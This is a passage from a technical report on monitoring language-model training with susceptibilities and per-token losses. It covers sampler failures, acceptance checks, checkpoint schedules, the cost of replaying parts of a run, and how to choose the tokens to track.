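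The lower loss of 0.81 reflects a different failure, in which the gradient fine-tuned the model on the bracket data while the noise scattered its weights. With the standard settings, the chain's average loss was below the checkpoint's loss in at least 21 of the 24 cases. This makes the estimated learning coefficient negative, which a true learning coefficient can't be.

Strong localization kept every chain in the region, but it also weakens the loss's influence on the draws. Ji and colleagues calculate that holding the weights within 5 per cent of their typical magnitude takes a $\gamma$ of about 700,000. At that strength the loss gradient is negligible, and the chain samples only the prior, which is Gaussian noise around the checkpoint. This is consistent with the variance formula, in which the loss shapes the draws only in directions where the curvature $h$ is large enough that $n\beta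 h$ exceeds $\gamma$. That requires a curvature above 0.16 at the standard settings and above 1,100 at $\gamma$ = 700,000.

Raising $n\beta$ along with $\gamma$ would keep the two in balance, but it would amplify the error from small batches. Going from $\gamma$ = 300, the value for the Pythia susceptibilities, to 700,000 is a factor of 2,300. If $n\beta$ grows by the same factor and the step size shrinks by it, the number of steps stays the same in the quadratic approximation, but the variance of the error from small batches becomes 2,300 times larger relative to the sampler's own noise. To compensate, batches would have to grow from 16 sequences to 37,000, or 38 million tokens, more than twice the training batch of the reference run. Ji and colleagues recommend constraining the draws to the region instead of relying on the chain to stay inside it.

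### What this means for susceptibilities

The experiment did not measure susceptibilities. Unlike the published susceptibility runs, it used one narrow task, short chains and no preconditioner. The Pythia-1.4B chains were 100 times as long and had three times the localization of the standard settings.

The Pythia-1.4B draws probably still moved too far. A preconditioner should change how fast a chain reaches its standard deviation of 0.058 in flat directions, but not the standard deviation itself. The displacements in Pythia-1B imply that typical weights have a magnitude of roughly 0.013 to 0.024. If the weights of Pythia-1.4B are similar, its chains moved them by two to five times their magnitude. The reward-model run used a $\gamma$ of 50,000, which gives a smaller standard deviation of 0.0045, perhaps a fifth to a third of a typical weight.

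Even when displacements are large, the covariance formula correctly gives the first-order response of the distribution the sampler draws from. But if that distribution consists mostly of damaged networks, the result may be a poor guide to how the trained network would respond to new data.

The full-model chains pose a more specific danger because their average enters every component's susceptibility. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the full-model draws assign every token the same probability. Every token then has the same loss, so the average excess loss $\bar d^{\,\text{full}}$ is zero, and only the estimator's first term, the negative average of $\phi_t d_t$, is left. If moving a single head hardly changes the predictions, $d_t$ stays close to the token's excess loss at the checkpoint. For a head with an average loss increase of 0.02, a token whose loss is 4 above the average gets a susceptibility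 of about −0.08, and a token whose loss is 1.5 below it gets +0.03. The measurement would then repeat the per-token losses while using many thousands of times as much compute.

This evidently did not happen in the 3-million-parameter model, where Baker and colleagues found very small correlations between susceptibilities and losses. Checking these correlations in a larger model takes almost no compute, since both sets of numbers are already on disk.

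Ji and colleagues did observe a related problem across their 154 training checkpoints. The whole-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the checkpoint's own loss, so monitoring it would have shown little beyond the loss curve. The wrecked models had a similar loss at every checkpoint, which made the rise in loss roughly a constant minus the loss before sampling. This relationship explained much less of the variation after step 2,000. The estimates for single components also tracked how well a simple probe could read the distance to the last open bracket from the network's activations, even after a correction for the overall loss. Estimates from a sampler that strays can therefore still reflect real development, but it is hard to say what they measure.

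### Evidence that the samplers work

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) compared five samplers on deep linear networks of up to about 100 million parameters. These networks only multiply their input by a series of matrices, and their learning coefficients can be calculated exactly. A sampler can estimate the same coefficient as $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss, so its estimate can be checked against the exact value. SGLD with the same type of preconditioner as in the Pythia susceptibility runs gave the most faithful results.

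No theorem explains this success. The usual proofs that SGLD converges require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, but the loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when there are two or more layers. The benchmark also checks only an average loss around an exact minimum, whereas a susceptibility is a covariance with the loss on a single token, usually around a checkpoint that is not at a minimum. A sampler could get the average right and still be too noisy to estimate the covariance.

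Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a real language model of this size, so the estimates have to be checked against another measure. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compared them with how strongly a model can be compressed before its loss rises by a set amount. A model whose loss tolerates large changes to its weights should have a low coefficient and compress well. In Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, those with higher estimates tended to be less compressible. When the compression consisted of rounding the weights, the relation was close to linear over much of training. This supports using the estimates to summarize a whole model, but not single heads or tokens. Both quantities also drift during training, so they could be correlated for other reasons.

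| Measurement | Largest model | Source | Size of the dense reference model by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning coefficient with a known answer | about 100 million | Hitchcock and Hoogland | 4,000 times |
| Susceptibilities of single components | 1.4 billion | Gordon and colleagues | 290 times |
| Learning coefficient of language models | 6.9 billion | Urdshals and colleagues | 58 times |
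| Whole-model covariances with benchmark losses | 9 billion | *Patterning in Practice* | 44 times |

Because the 9-billion-parameter run did not measure components, it shows only that the sampler can run at that size.

### Clusters in larger models

Gordon and colleagues offer the best evidence that component susceptibilities stay meaningful as models grow. They tested whether the tokens in each of 510 clusters from Pythia-14M also have similar susceptibilities in larger models. For each model, they linked every token to its 45 nearest neighbours and calculated each cluster's conductance, which is roughly the share of its links that lead outside the cluster. A random set of tokens has a conductance near 1. The Pythia-14M clusters had conductances significantly below 1 in all five larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters.

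So the chains in the larger models did not produce pure noise, even if they moved the weights by several times their magnitude. But the test is fairly lenient, because many clusters contain a single token, such as an opening bracket in similar formulas, and almost any measurement that depends on the text would keep those together.

Searching for clusters directly in the larger models was less successful.

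| Model | Components | $n\beta$ | Steps between draws | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 32 | 3 | 55 | 510 |
| Pythia-31M | 56 | 3 | 120 | 358 |
| Pythia-70M | 56 | 3 | 200 | 254 |
| Pythia-160M | 158 | 3 | 140 | 311 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 | 10 | 160 | 241 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 410 | 10 | 160 | 249 |

Nearly all of the clusters in the larger models were interpretable, but most matched patterns already known from Pythia-14M. A model with 100 times as many parameters yielded only half as many patterns, although one would expect it to distinguish more. As explanations besides the difficulty of sampling, Gordon and colleagues suggest that distances become noisier with more components and that larger models respond to more patterns at once, which could blur the clusters.

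Without a loss gradient, the Pythia-14M control still produced 288 clusters, more than the full method found in three of the larger models, which makes the low counts more worrying. But the count doesn't reflect the quality of the clusters, which was worse in the control. They were smaller, averaging 567 tokens rather than the full method's 976, and did not separate opening from closing quotation marks, as the full method did. The strongest shared pattern also explained 87 per cent of the variance rather than 71, so the components were harder to tell apart. Gordon and colleagues report this control only for Pythia-14M, so we can't tell how much the loss gradient contributed to the clusters that persist at 1.4 billion parameters.

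Rerunning the Pythia-70M experiment with four times as many draws could test the sampling explanation with little compute. Measuring the model's 56 components takes about 23 GPU-hours by the operation count, so the longer run would take less than 1,000 GPU-hours even at a tenth of the assumed efficiency. If the number of clusters rises well above 254, the original run was too short, and larger models probably need more draws too.

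### An acceptance test

Before running a large measurement, the engineers can test the software on a deep linear network with a known learning coefficient and on Pythia-14M, where they can compare the clusters with the published ones. They can then apply the following checks to the full-length runs of the two finalists from the search. The thresholds are judgement calls, except for the limits in the second check, which come from the Pythia-1B study.

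1. **Trace.** The average loss stays above the checkpoint's value and levels off. Between the first and second half of the draws it changes by less than a tenth of the total rise.
2. **Distance.** At the draws, the loss has risen by at most 0.1 and the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions is at most 0.02. This applies to the full-model chains as well.
3. **Repeatability.** Susceptibilities from two separate pairs of chains have a correlation of at least 0.5 over tokens, after subtracting the response that the components share.
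4. **Gaussian control.** The susceptibilities differ from those calculated with Gaussian noise of the same size by more than the two pairs of chains differ from each other.
5. **Losses.** The susceptibilities are not simply a rescaled copy of the per-token losses.
6. **Settings.** Both finalists give similar patterns over tokens, even if the absolute sizes differ.

The search produces almost all the data for these checks. The Gaussian control requires evaluations but no sampling steps. Running it for one finalist on the five test components at three checkpoints adds about 3,300 GPU-hours, or $6,700.

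If the second check fails, the engineers can still proceed with the plan, but they should describe the results as responses to large perturbations, not as properties of the checkpoint. If only the fourth check fails, they can drop the chains and use Gaussian draws for the whole measurement, which takes about a ninth of the computation.

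## Keeping fewer checkpoints

Recording per-token losses costs $11 per checkpoint, so a project can do it almost as often as it likes. It has to choose carefully where to measure susceptibilities, which cost about $500,000 for all layers. It also has to decide early which weights to keep.

### What wide spacing hides

Suppose a model starts to improve on a group of tokens at step 40,300 and stops at step 42,300. In the reference run, these 2,000 steps take 4.6 hours. With a checkpoint every 500 steps, four checkpoints fall inside the change, and engineers can see it start, speed up and level off. With one every 1,000 steps, two fall inside, which is enough to show that the change was gradual. With one every 10,000 steps, engineers can see that the model improved between steps 40,000 and 50,000, but the improvement could have taken all 10,000 steps or any hundred of them.

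If a change lasts $d$ steps and the checkpoints are $s$ steps apart, $d/s$ checkpoints fall inside the change on average. When $d$ is smaller than $s$, $d/s$ is also the probability that at least one does. Estimating the onset as midway between the checkpoints on either side of it gives a typical error of $s/\sqrt{12}$. Two onsets $g$ steps apart appear in the right order only if a checkpoint falls between them, which happens with probability $g/s$, or 1 if $g$ is larger than $s$.

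| Spacing in steps | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints in the reference run | 1,880 | 940 | 94 |
| Average number inside a 2,000-step change | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Typical error in the onset | 144 steps | 289 steps | 2,890 steps |
| Chance of ordering two onsets 600 steps apart | 100% | 60% | 6% |
| Chance of catching a structure that exists for 2,000 steps | 100% | 100% | 20% |

These figures assume that a change is visible as soon as it begins, but in practice noise delays detection. The last row matters most because a temporary structure may leave no evidence in later checkpoints, whereas a lasting change leaves evidence in all of them. The widest schedule would miss a temporary structure four times out of five, with no sign that anything was missed.

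Checkpoint spacings from smaller models may also not suit larger ones. Pythia trained on about 2 million tokens per step, while the reference run uses 16 million, so 2,000 Pythia steps cover as much text as 260 steps of the reference run. If development depends on the amount of text rather than the number of updates, a spacing copied from Pythia would be about eight times too wide.

### A temporary solution

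Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a structure that appears and then disappears during training. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters to predict the next output in a series of examples. The outputs in each series depend on eight hidden coefficients, together called a task, plus some noise. A model can estimate the coefficients from the examples by ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any task. It can also memorise the training tasks and work out which one fits the examples, which is more accurate for those tasks but less accurate for new ones.

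Models trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved to the memorised solution, so their loss on new tasks fell and then rose. In runs of 150,000 steps, this loss was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, step 3,300 with 46 and step 14,700 with 128. Carroll and colleagues could locate these low points because they had 2,203 checkpoints per run. Saving a checkpoint every 10,000 steps would leave none between steps 0 and 10,000, where the first two low points lie. Someone with only the final model might conclude that it had never come close to ridge regression.

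The average training loss does not reveal the switch to the memorised solution, because that solution predicts the training tasks better and so the switch looks like ordinary progress. The reversal appeared in the loss on tasks outside the training data. A tracked token set should therefore include some kinds of text that are rare or absent in training.

The proposed explanation comes from Bayesian statistics. After $n$ examples, the theory favours the solution with the lower value of

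$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is its loss and $\lambda$ its local learning coefficient. Suppose the general solution has a loss 0.001 higher than the memorised one, but a learning coefficient lower by 10. The formula then favours the general solution up to about 117,000 examples. If the gap in loss is only half as large, the switch comes at about 250,000, so a temporary solution should last longer when its rival is only slightly better. But gradient training isn't Bayesian inference. The theory also implies that memorisation always wins eventually, whereas the models with 362 or more tasks stayed near ridge regression to the end. The formula may explain why such episodes happen, but a planner can't use it to predict when.

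Language models also lose abilities during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that, during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, models answered 6.4 to 56.1 per cent of benchmark questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the last. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since answers can switch back and forth between checkpoints.

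### A developmental account from four checkpoints

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) tracked susceptibilities through the training of the 3-million-parameter transformer that Baker and colleagues had studied. They measured all 16 heads on 260,000 tokens and plotted each token as a point on a map using UMAP, which is designed to keep tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. The maps show four checkpoints, at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900.

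At step 900, the tokens formed a thin band with little order, and a single pattern across the heads explained 98.8 per cent of the variance. By step 9,000, a group of spaces and line breaks had split off from the band. By step 17,500, tokens that complete a repeated phrase had moved to one side, and the second principal component explained 6.4 per cent of the variance among these tokens, up from 2.3 per cent. This agrees with earlier work on the same model, which found that its copying heads developed mostly between steps 9,000 and 17,500. In the final map, the group of spaces had rejoined the band as a fin, ordered by how many spaces came before each token. The model apparently learns to count spaces, although the study doesn't explain how.

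Four maps were enough partly because the researchers chose the checkpoints using stage boundaries that an earlier study had found in the curve of the model's learning coefficient. A new frontier model would have no known boundaries to use. The researchers also plotted average susceptibilities for each type of token over the whole run, but didn't state how many checkpoints these curves use. The curves show when some changes began, which the maps can't. For repeated phrases, the susceptibilities began to rise slowly around step 2,000 and then rapidly shortly before step 10,000. The maps date some events only very roughly. The fin joined the second end of the band at some point in the last 32,400 steps, nearly two thirds of the run.

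Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more models with different random seeds. The final maps looked much alike, including the fin, although different heads did the copying. But the spaces split off from the band in seeds 1 and 2 and not in seeds 3 and 4. The cause is unknown, though the spacing between checkpoints may be partly responsible. The maps use the same four steps for every seed, even though the stage boundaries differ slightly, so in seeds 3 and 4 the spaces could have split off and rejoined between two maps. More checkpoints around step 9,000 would show whether the seeds really develop differently.

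### Choosing a schedule

An even schedule is too coarse at the start, when the model changes fastest. Pythia's 154 checkpoints are at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. When Ji and colleagues perturbed the weights of Pythia-1B, the loss rose roughly as a quadratic term plus a smaller quartic term. The quartic term's size relative to the quadratic term peaked between steps 128 and 512. Checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart from the start would have missed this peak.

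Stretching Pythia's schedule of 11 early checkpoints and 143 evenly spaced ones over the 940,000 steps of the reference run would leave no checkpoints between step 512 and about step 6,600. It is better to keep doubling the step number up to 4,096, which takes three more checkpoints, and then space the other 140 about 6,700 steps apart.

Researchers often thin such series further. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, keeping all the early ones but mostly only every tenth later one. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, it keeps only steps 1,000 and 3,000. That could be too few to follow an episode like the one in Pythia-160M described earlier, when accuracy at choosing between two names fell below chance and then recovered. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) also uses checkpoints that are dense early and sparse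 later. It dates each change in a model's grasp of grammar to one of these checkpoints, so the dates are least precise late in training.

Isolated checkpoints can also mislead because results fluctuate from one to the next. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares models with and without an extra phase of training on artificial data. In one comparison, the extra phase raised a grammar score by 2.93 points at step 10,000 but lowered it by 0.28 points on average over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000. When checkpoints are widely spaced, saving one or two extra checkpoints close to several of them helps show how much the measurements vary over a short time.

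A project also doesn't have to measure susceptibilities at every checkpoint it keeps. If a layer's susceptibilities differ between steps 40,000 and 50,000, and the archive has weights for every 1,000 steps, engineers can measure a checkpoint near the middle and repeat the search in whichever half contains the change. Three or four measurements locate the change to within 1,000 steps. Each costs about $8,000 for a single layer, including the full-model chains. The search works only for lasting changes larger than the sampling noise, so it can't find a structure that forms and disappears between the two endpoints.

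### Extra checkpoints when the losses move

Per-token losses take little enough compute to measure at every recovery save, so they can help in choosing which checkpoints to keep. If the loss on many tokens of one type falls at once, the software can keep the weights from that period instead of deleting them.

An alarm comes only after the change has begun, so the software also needs some earlier checkpoints. Keeping the weights from the last 20 recovery saves takes 16 TB and covers 16 hours, or about 7,000 steps. The software can then wait for two or three more evaluations to confirm a change and still have the weights from when it began. The alarm should go off when the loss drops on an unusual number of tokens within a group, because losses on single tokens drop throughout training and would set it off constantly.

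Such alarms can easily fail. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested three standard methods for detecting sudden changes, using networks that learn from unlabelled data, though none were language models. Even the best combinations of signal and method, selected after the fact, caught only 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs (passes through the training data). They also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. Per-token losses may work better because they are more detailed, but in Baker and colleagues' small model they were almost uncorrelated with susceptibilities, so the network might reorganise without setting off an alarm. Triggered checkpoints should therefore only supplement a fixed schedule.

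### Replaying part of the run

A project can also keep just a few full training states. If part of the run later looks interesting, the project can resume training from the last state saved before that part and save checkpoints as densely as needed. In the reference run, 1,000 steps take about 0.1 per cent of the training computation, or 27,000 GPU-hours, and cost $53,000. If the project saves a full state every 10,000 steps, reaching a random point takes 5,000 steps on average and costs about $270,000.

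For the dense model, replay is a poor substitute for storage. At the assumed prices, storing one set of weights for a year costs about $190, as much as four training steps. Storing the weights every 1,000 steps costs $180,000 a year, less than one average replay. The mixture-of-experts variant is cheaper to train and has larger checkpoints, which makes replay more attractive. Storing its full states every 10,000 steps costs $316,000 a year, plus $33,000 for each replay, on average. Storing its weights every 1,000 steps costs $451,000 a year, so replay is cheaper if the project needs it no more than four times a year. For either model, replay is also useful for examining steps between saved checkpoints.

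An exact replay needs the following:

- the full training state, including the position in the learning-rate schedule;
- the same batches in the same order, including any that the engineers skipped after a jump in the loss;
- the state of every random number generator;
- the same software versions, GPU type and division of work across GPUs.

A project has to prepare for exact replay before training. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) lists the controls it used, including fixed seeds in four software libraries, deterministic algorithms and a reset of the random generators for every small batch. According to the paper, exact replay generally can't be guaranteed afterwards for a model trained conventionally. PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results across releases or devices.

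Even with the same data and seeds, adding numbers in a different order can make training runs diverge, just as it can change the losses in an evaluation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training kernels that fix the order and reports "minimal performance overhead", though this is the developers' own assessment. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that all 2,100 fine-tuning steps tested on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters came out identical to the last bit, but repeating thousands of pretraining steps on 11,600 GPUs is a much harder test.

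*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with a model of 1.6 billion parameters whose training anyone can check step by step on different hardware. The software fixes the order of every sum and computes each random number from a seed and a position. It also defines the training text as a single stream that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. On six machines, training ran about five times slower than with optimised PyTorch. The same slowdown would add $200 million to the cost of the reference run, far too much for monitoring alone. A project that replays training on the original type of hardware doesn't need results to match across different hardware, so it could use faster deterministic kernels.

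An inexact replay may still be useful. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) cites experiments by Kwok and colleagues in which small changes to the weights had large effects early in training and much smaller ones later. A replay that starts late in training should therefore stay closer to the original run than one that starts early. The study of stepwise learning found that token losses tended to drop at similar times in separate runs, so a replay might reproduce the timing of the main drops even if its weights differ. It is less certain to reproduce brief episodes, since the spaces in the small transformer did not split off in every seed.

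Engineers can test replay before they depend on it. Truong ran the same continuation twice from an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of a small transformer and required every weight, optimizer variable and output score to match exactly. Matching accuracy alone would have been too weak a test, because different runs can round to the same accuracy. Repeating 50 steps at three points in the reference run costs about $8,000.

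### Testing a schedule on public checkpoints

No published study seems to have thinned a dense series of language-model checkpoints and measured how much information remains in the per-token losses or susceptibilities. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) tests thinning for networks trained on video, using the history of each frame's loss to find labelling errors. Wrong labels remained fairly easy to find after moderate thinning, because they kept the loss high for much of training. Frames in the wrong order affected the loss more briefly, and a standard detection score for them, on which 50 is chance, fell from 78.5 with all checkpoints to 70.8 with every second one, 62.4 with every fifth and 52.3 with every tenth.

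Carroll and colleagues compared checkpoint schedules on transformers using principal component analysis of the models' outputs. Using only the logarithmically spaced checkpoints gave similar results to using all 2,203, while using only the evenly spaced ones gave fairly different results. Part of the difference may arise because the analysis counts every checkpoint equally, so a logarithmic schedule gives more weight to early training. The comparison wasn't meant to find the smallest sufficient number of checkpoints, and the logarithmic series was still dense, with one about every 120 steps around step 10,000, so it doesn't show that 20 or 50 would be enough.

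A thinning study on public checkpoints would be cheap for losses. OPEN-1B is a good candidate because Donaghy and colleagues released a checkpoint every 100 steps, roughly 850 in total. The study could proceed as follows:

1. Evaluate ten million tokens at every checkpoint, which takes about 20 GPU-hours by the operation count.
2. Sort the tokens into groups, such as repeated names or closing brackets, and use half of each group to date lasting and temporary changes in the full series.
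3. Keep every second, fifth, tenth and hundredth checkpoint, and repeat this with different starting points so that the result doesn't depend on lucky timing. Also try logarithmic and triggered schedules with the same number of checkpoints.
4. Use the other half of the tokens to count how many changes each schedule finds, how large the errors in their dates are, how many pairs it puts in the right order and how many false changes it reports.

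The same test for susceptibilities could use Pythia-14M. By the operation count, measuring its 32 components on 100,000 tokens at all 154 checkpoints takes about 110 GPU-hours, but the real figure could be ten to a hundred times higher, as with the 3-million-parameter transformer. With Pythia-1B, the study should leave out step 116,000, because *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the released file is wrong. Both Pythia models' later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so they can't show changes shorter than that.

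## Tracking fewer tokens

Evaluating 10 million tokens once costs $11, so tracking fewer tokens would save almost nothing on per-token losses. It would save much more on susceptibilities, because the software evaluates the whole set at 400 draws for every component. Measuring all 126 layers of the reference run at one checkpoint would cost about $1 million with 10 million tokens, more than half of it for evaluations, and about $500,000 with 1 million tokens. How small the set can be depends on whether the engineers want to follow a known pattern or discover new ones.

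### Known and unknown patterns

Tracking a known pattern, such as the second mention of a name, takes tens or hundreds of examples, which a program can collect. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into eight categories from earlier work, including numbers, brackets and the beginnings of words, and averaged the susceptibilities in each. A token counted as part of a repeated phrase if it had already appeared right after the same token in the context, and if it followed that token at most 5 per cent of the time in general. The average for this category was enough to show when copying developed.

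The averages would not have revealed the fin of spacing tokens, because a single average over all spaces can't show how they are ordered. The researchers saw the fin only because their maps covered general text, which happened to contain runs of spaces of many lengths. Engineers can notice an unknown pattern only if the set they track already contains enough examples of it, even though nobody would have known to look for them.

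Dropping single tokens from a set doesn't reduce the computation, because the model has to process the text before a token to compute its loss, and the compute formulas count every processed token. Tracking one token from each of 10,000 documents, with 1,024 tokens of text processed per document, takes about as much computation as tracking 10 million tokens. The engineers should therefore choose whole passages and record the loss on every token in them.

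### How many examples a rare pattern needs

If a pattern makes up a fraction $f$ of all tokens, a random set of $q$ tokens contains $qf$ examples on average, and the chance that it contains none is about $e^{-qf}$. In the 780,000 tokens that Gordon and colleagues sampled, one cluster consists of 60 em dashes used as separators, or one in 13,000 tokens. A random set of 10,000 tokens would contain 0.77 of them on average and none 46 per cent of the time.

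Their clustering algorithm rejects groups of fewer than 20 tokens. A random sample of 260,000 tokens would contain 20 of these em dashes on average, but nearly half of such samples would contain fewer. A 95 per cent chance of getting at least 20 requires about 360,000 tokens. The frequencies in a real training mix would differ, because this dataset contains 60,000 tokens from each of 13 sources, regardless of each source's share of the training data. The cluster may also leave out some em dashes with the same function.

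More examples make a pattern's mean loss more precise. If the losses on single examples have a standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $m$ independent examples has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. For the change in mean loss between two checkpoints, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the changes on single examples. It is usually smaller, because the same tokens appear both times and hard ones tend to stay hard. The table assumes standard deviations of 2 for losses and 0.8 for changes. Measurements from a pilot run should replace these values.

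| Examples | Standard error of mean loss | Standard error of a change | Random tokens needed for this many em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 260,000 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 1.3 million |
| 250 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 3.3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 13 million |

A drop from 6 to 1 would be obvious from a handful of examples, but a decline of 0.1 takes about 250 examples to reach two standard errors. If the engineers search 500 patterns at once, more than 20 will pass that threshold by chance, so a search needs a stricter threshold, perhaps four standard errors.

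Examples from the same document are not independent. Suppose 60 em dashes come from six documents with ten each, and their losses have a correlation of 0.3 within a document. They are equivalent to 60/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 16, independent examples. Many short passages are therefore better than a few long ones, provided each includes enough context for the pattern.

Tracking more tokens also can't remove fluctuations in the model itself, which may shift all examples of a pattern together. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, the sign of the difference in a grammar score reversed in five or six of 12 comparisons, depending on which checkpoints went into the average. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints reduces these fluctuations more than adding tokens does. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 465 models and 30 benchmarks, found that such averaging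 also made small models better predictors of large ones.

For susceptibilities, the sampler sets a similar limit. A pattern's average susceptibility is a covariance between the component's loss change and the pattern's average excess loss, and all its tokens share the same 400 draws. Even if the draws are independent, a correlation near zero has a standard error of 0.05, no matter how many tokens are averaged. Beyond a few hundred examples of a pattern, more draws are probably a better use of resources than more tokens.

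### Ways of choosing the tokens

| Method | Favours | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random from the training mix | Common patterns | Rare patterns and small sources |
| Equal numbers from each source | Patterns specific to small sources | Rare patterns spread over many sources |
| Equal numbers from clusters in a small model | Patterns the small model has learned | Abilities it lacks |
| Largest changes in loss so far | What the model has already learned, and noise | Tokens that are about to change |
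| Examples of chosen patterns | What someone expected | Everything else |

The unweighted mean loss of the tracked tokens is an unbiased estimate of the average loss only if the tokens are selected at random. That mean can also serve as the overall loss $L$ in the susceptibility estimate. A balanced set overrepresents rare patterns, which would distort the unweighted mean, so the software has to either weight each group by its share of the training text or estimate $L$ from a separate set of randomly selected tokens.

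Sampling equally from each source also affects which patterns researchers find. A thirteenth of the tokens in the study by Gordon and colleagues come from computer-generated maths problems with fixed wording, so their catalogue includes clusters for the word "be" after "Let" and for the double space between multiple-choice options. Anyone who balances a new set of tokens over these clusters gives such patterns the same emphasis.

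Balancing by cluster, unlike balancing by token identity, ensures that the set includes different uses of the same token. For example, "00" belongs to one cluster when it gives the minutes in a time and to another when it is part of a hexadecimal number. Cluster quotas also prevent common patterns from crowding out rare ones, since the largest cluster of prepositions has 7,071 tokens and the em dash cluster has 60. But the 510 clusters average 976 tokens each, which leaves about 36 per cent of the sample in no cluster, and a set chosen by cluster quotas alone would omit those tokens.

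Choosing the tokens whose losses changed most at earlier checkpoints tends to select tokens whose main change is over. It misses tokens whose losses are still on their first plateau. It also selects some tokens whose losses changed a lot only because of random fluctuations, so the selected tokens' losses will tend to change less afterwards.

Loss histories are still useful for grouping tokens. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) took 500 examples of an artificial reasoning task with five known skills and grouped them by their losses at 120 checkpoints in each of several runs. The groups matched the skills with 61 per cent accuracy, compared with 38 per cent for groups based on the trained model's internal representations.

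Other skills are hard to identify from the loss curves. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed 5,000 output tokens while a 9-million-parameter model learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the tokens by loss curve separated the digit positions but not the cases that require carrying a 1. Carries made up at most 51 per cent of any group, compared with 97 per cent when the researchers first split the loss changes along directions in weight space. A set of tokens balanced across loss-curve groups could therefore contain too few carries without anyone noticing. Splitting the loss changes first gives better groups, but it requires frequent checkpoints and information about the curvature of the loss. The researchers say both requirements are obstacles to using the method on larger models.

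### Whether a small model can choose for a large one

Many of Pythia-14M's clusters stay together in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they are a reasonable source of examples for a larger model. The engineers should transfer the passages rather than the token IDs, because another tokenizer may split them differently. Wang and colleagues attribute the importance of spaces in their small transformer partly to its tokenizer, which often encodes a space as a separate token. Pythia's tokenizer has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so it produces far fewer spacing tokens for the same passage.

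Clusters from a small model can't, however, distinguish patterns that the model hasn't learned. The reason follows from the theory that Gordon and colleagues use. They describe the training data as a combination of patterns in contexts, numbered $\alpha$, and patterns in the tokens that follow, numbered $\beta$. The vector of a token's susceptibilities over all components is then

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi.$$

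The score $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how strong a pair of patterns is in this token and context, and depends only on the data. The vector $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to the pair, and $\bar\chi$ is the same for all tokens. If the model has not learned a pattern, its response to that pattern is close to zero. Two tokens that differ only in that pattern therefore get almost the same susceptibilities and probably end up in the same cluster.

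For example, Pythia-14M has one cluster for "True" and "False" as answers to maths problems. A much larger model may be able to solve only some of these problems, and the interesting changes during training would be in the harder ones. Twenty tokens drawn at random from this cluster might include no answers to the harder problems.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* that a smaller model can choose good test examples for a larger one, even without any predictions from the larger model. They aim to estimate the larger model's performance with less data, and a small model can help with that without covering every ability. A monitoring set, however, needs examples of abilities that the small model lacks.

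To find them, the engineers can run 100 million candidate tokens through an earlier large model and a small model, and pick passages with many tokens that the large model predicts well and the small one badly. This costs about $110 if the earlier model is the same size as the reference model. The candidate text should be absent from both models' training data, because otherwise the method also finds passages that the large model has memorised. The method still misses passages that require abilities the earlier model lacks. For those, the engineers can only include difficult text, such as long proofs, and hope that it contains the right examples.

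Researchers can measure the bias towards expected patterns on Pythia-14M. They would hide 100 of its 510 clusters, choose a smaller set of tokens using only the other 410, and run the clustering again on those tokens. The number of hidden clusters that reappear shows how well the method finds patterns that nobody listed in advance. The test needs no new sampling if the original susceptibilities are available.

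### Evidence from small benchmarks

Several recent studies have looked for small subsets of a benchmark that rank models as the full benchmark does. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) compared 18 audio models and found that scores on 50 samples, about 0.3 per cent of the full benchmark, correlated at 0.934 with the full scores. But a high correlation is easy to reach when the models differ widely, and neighbouring checkpoints of one run usually have similar scores.

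Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, therefore measured how far apart two models' accuracies must be for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. In published results for several hundred models, 10 questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU required a difference of 20 points with random selection, and no method got below 3 points. With about 250 or more questions, random selection was competitive with the other methods, and every method required a difference of 2 points or less.

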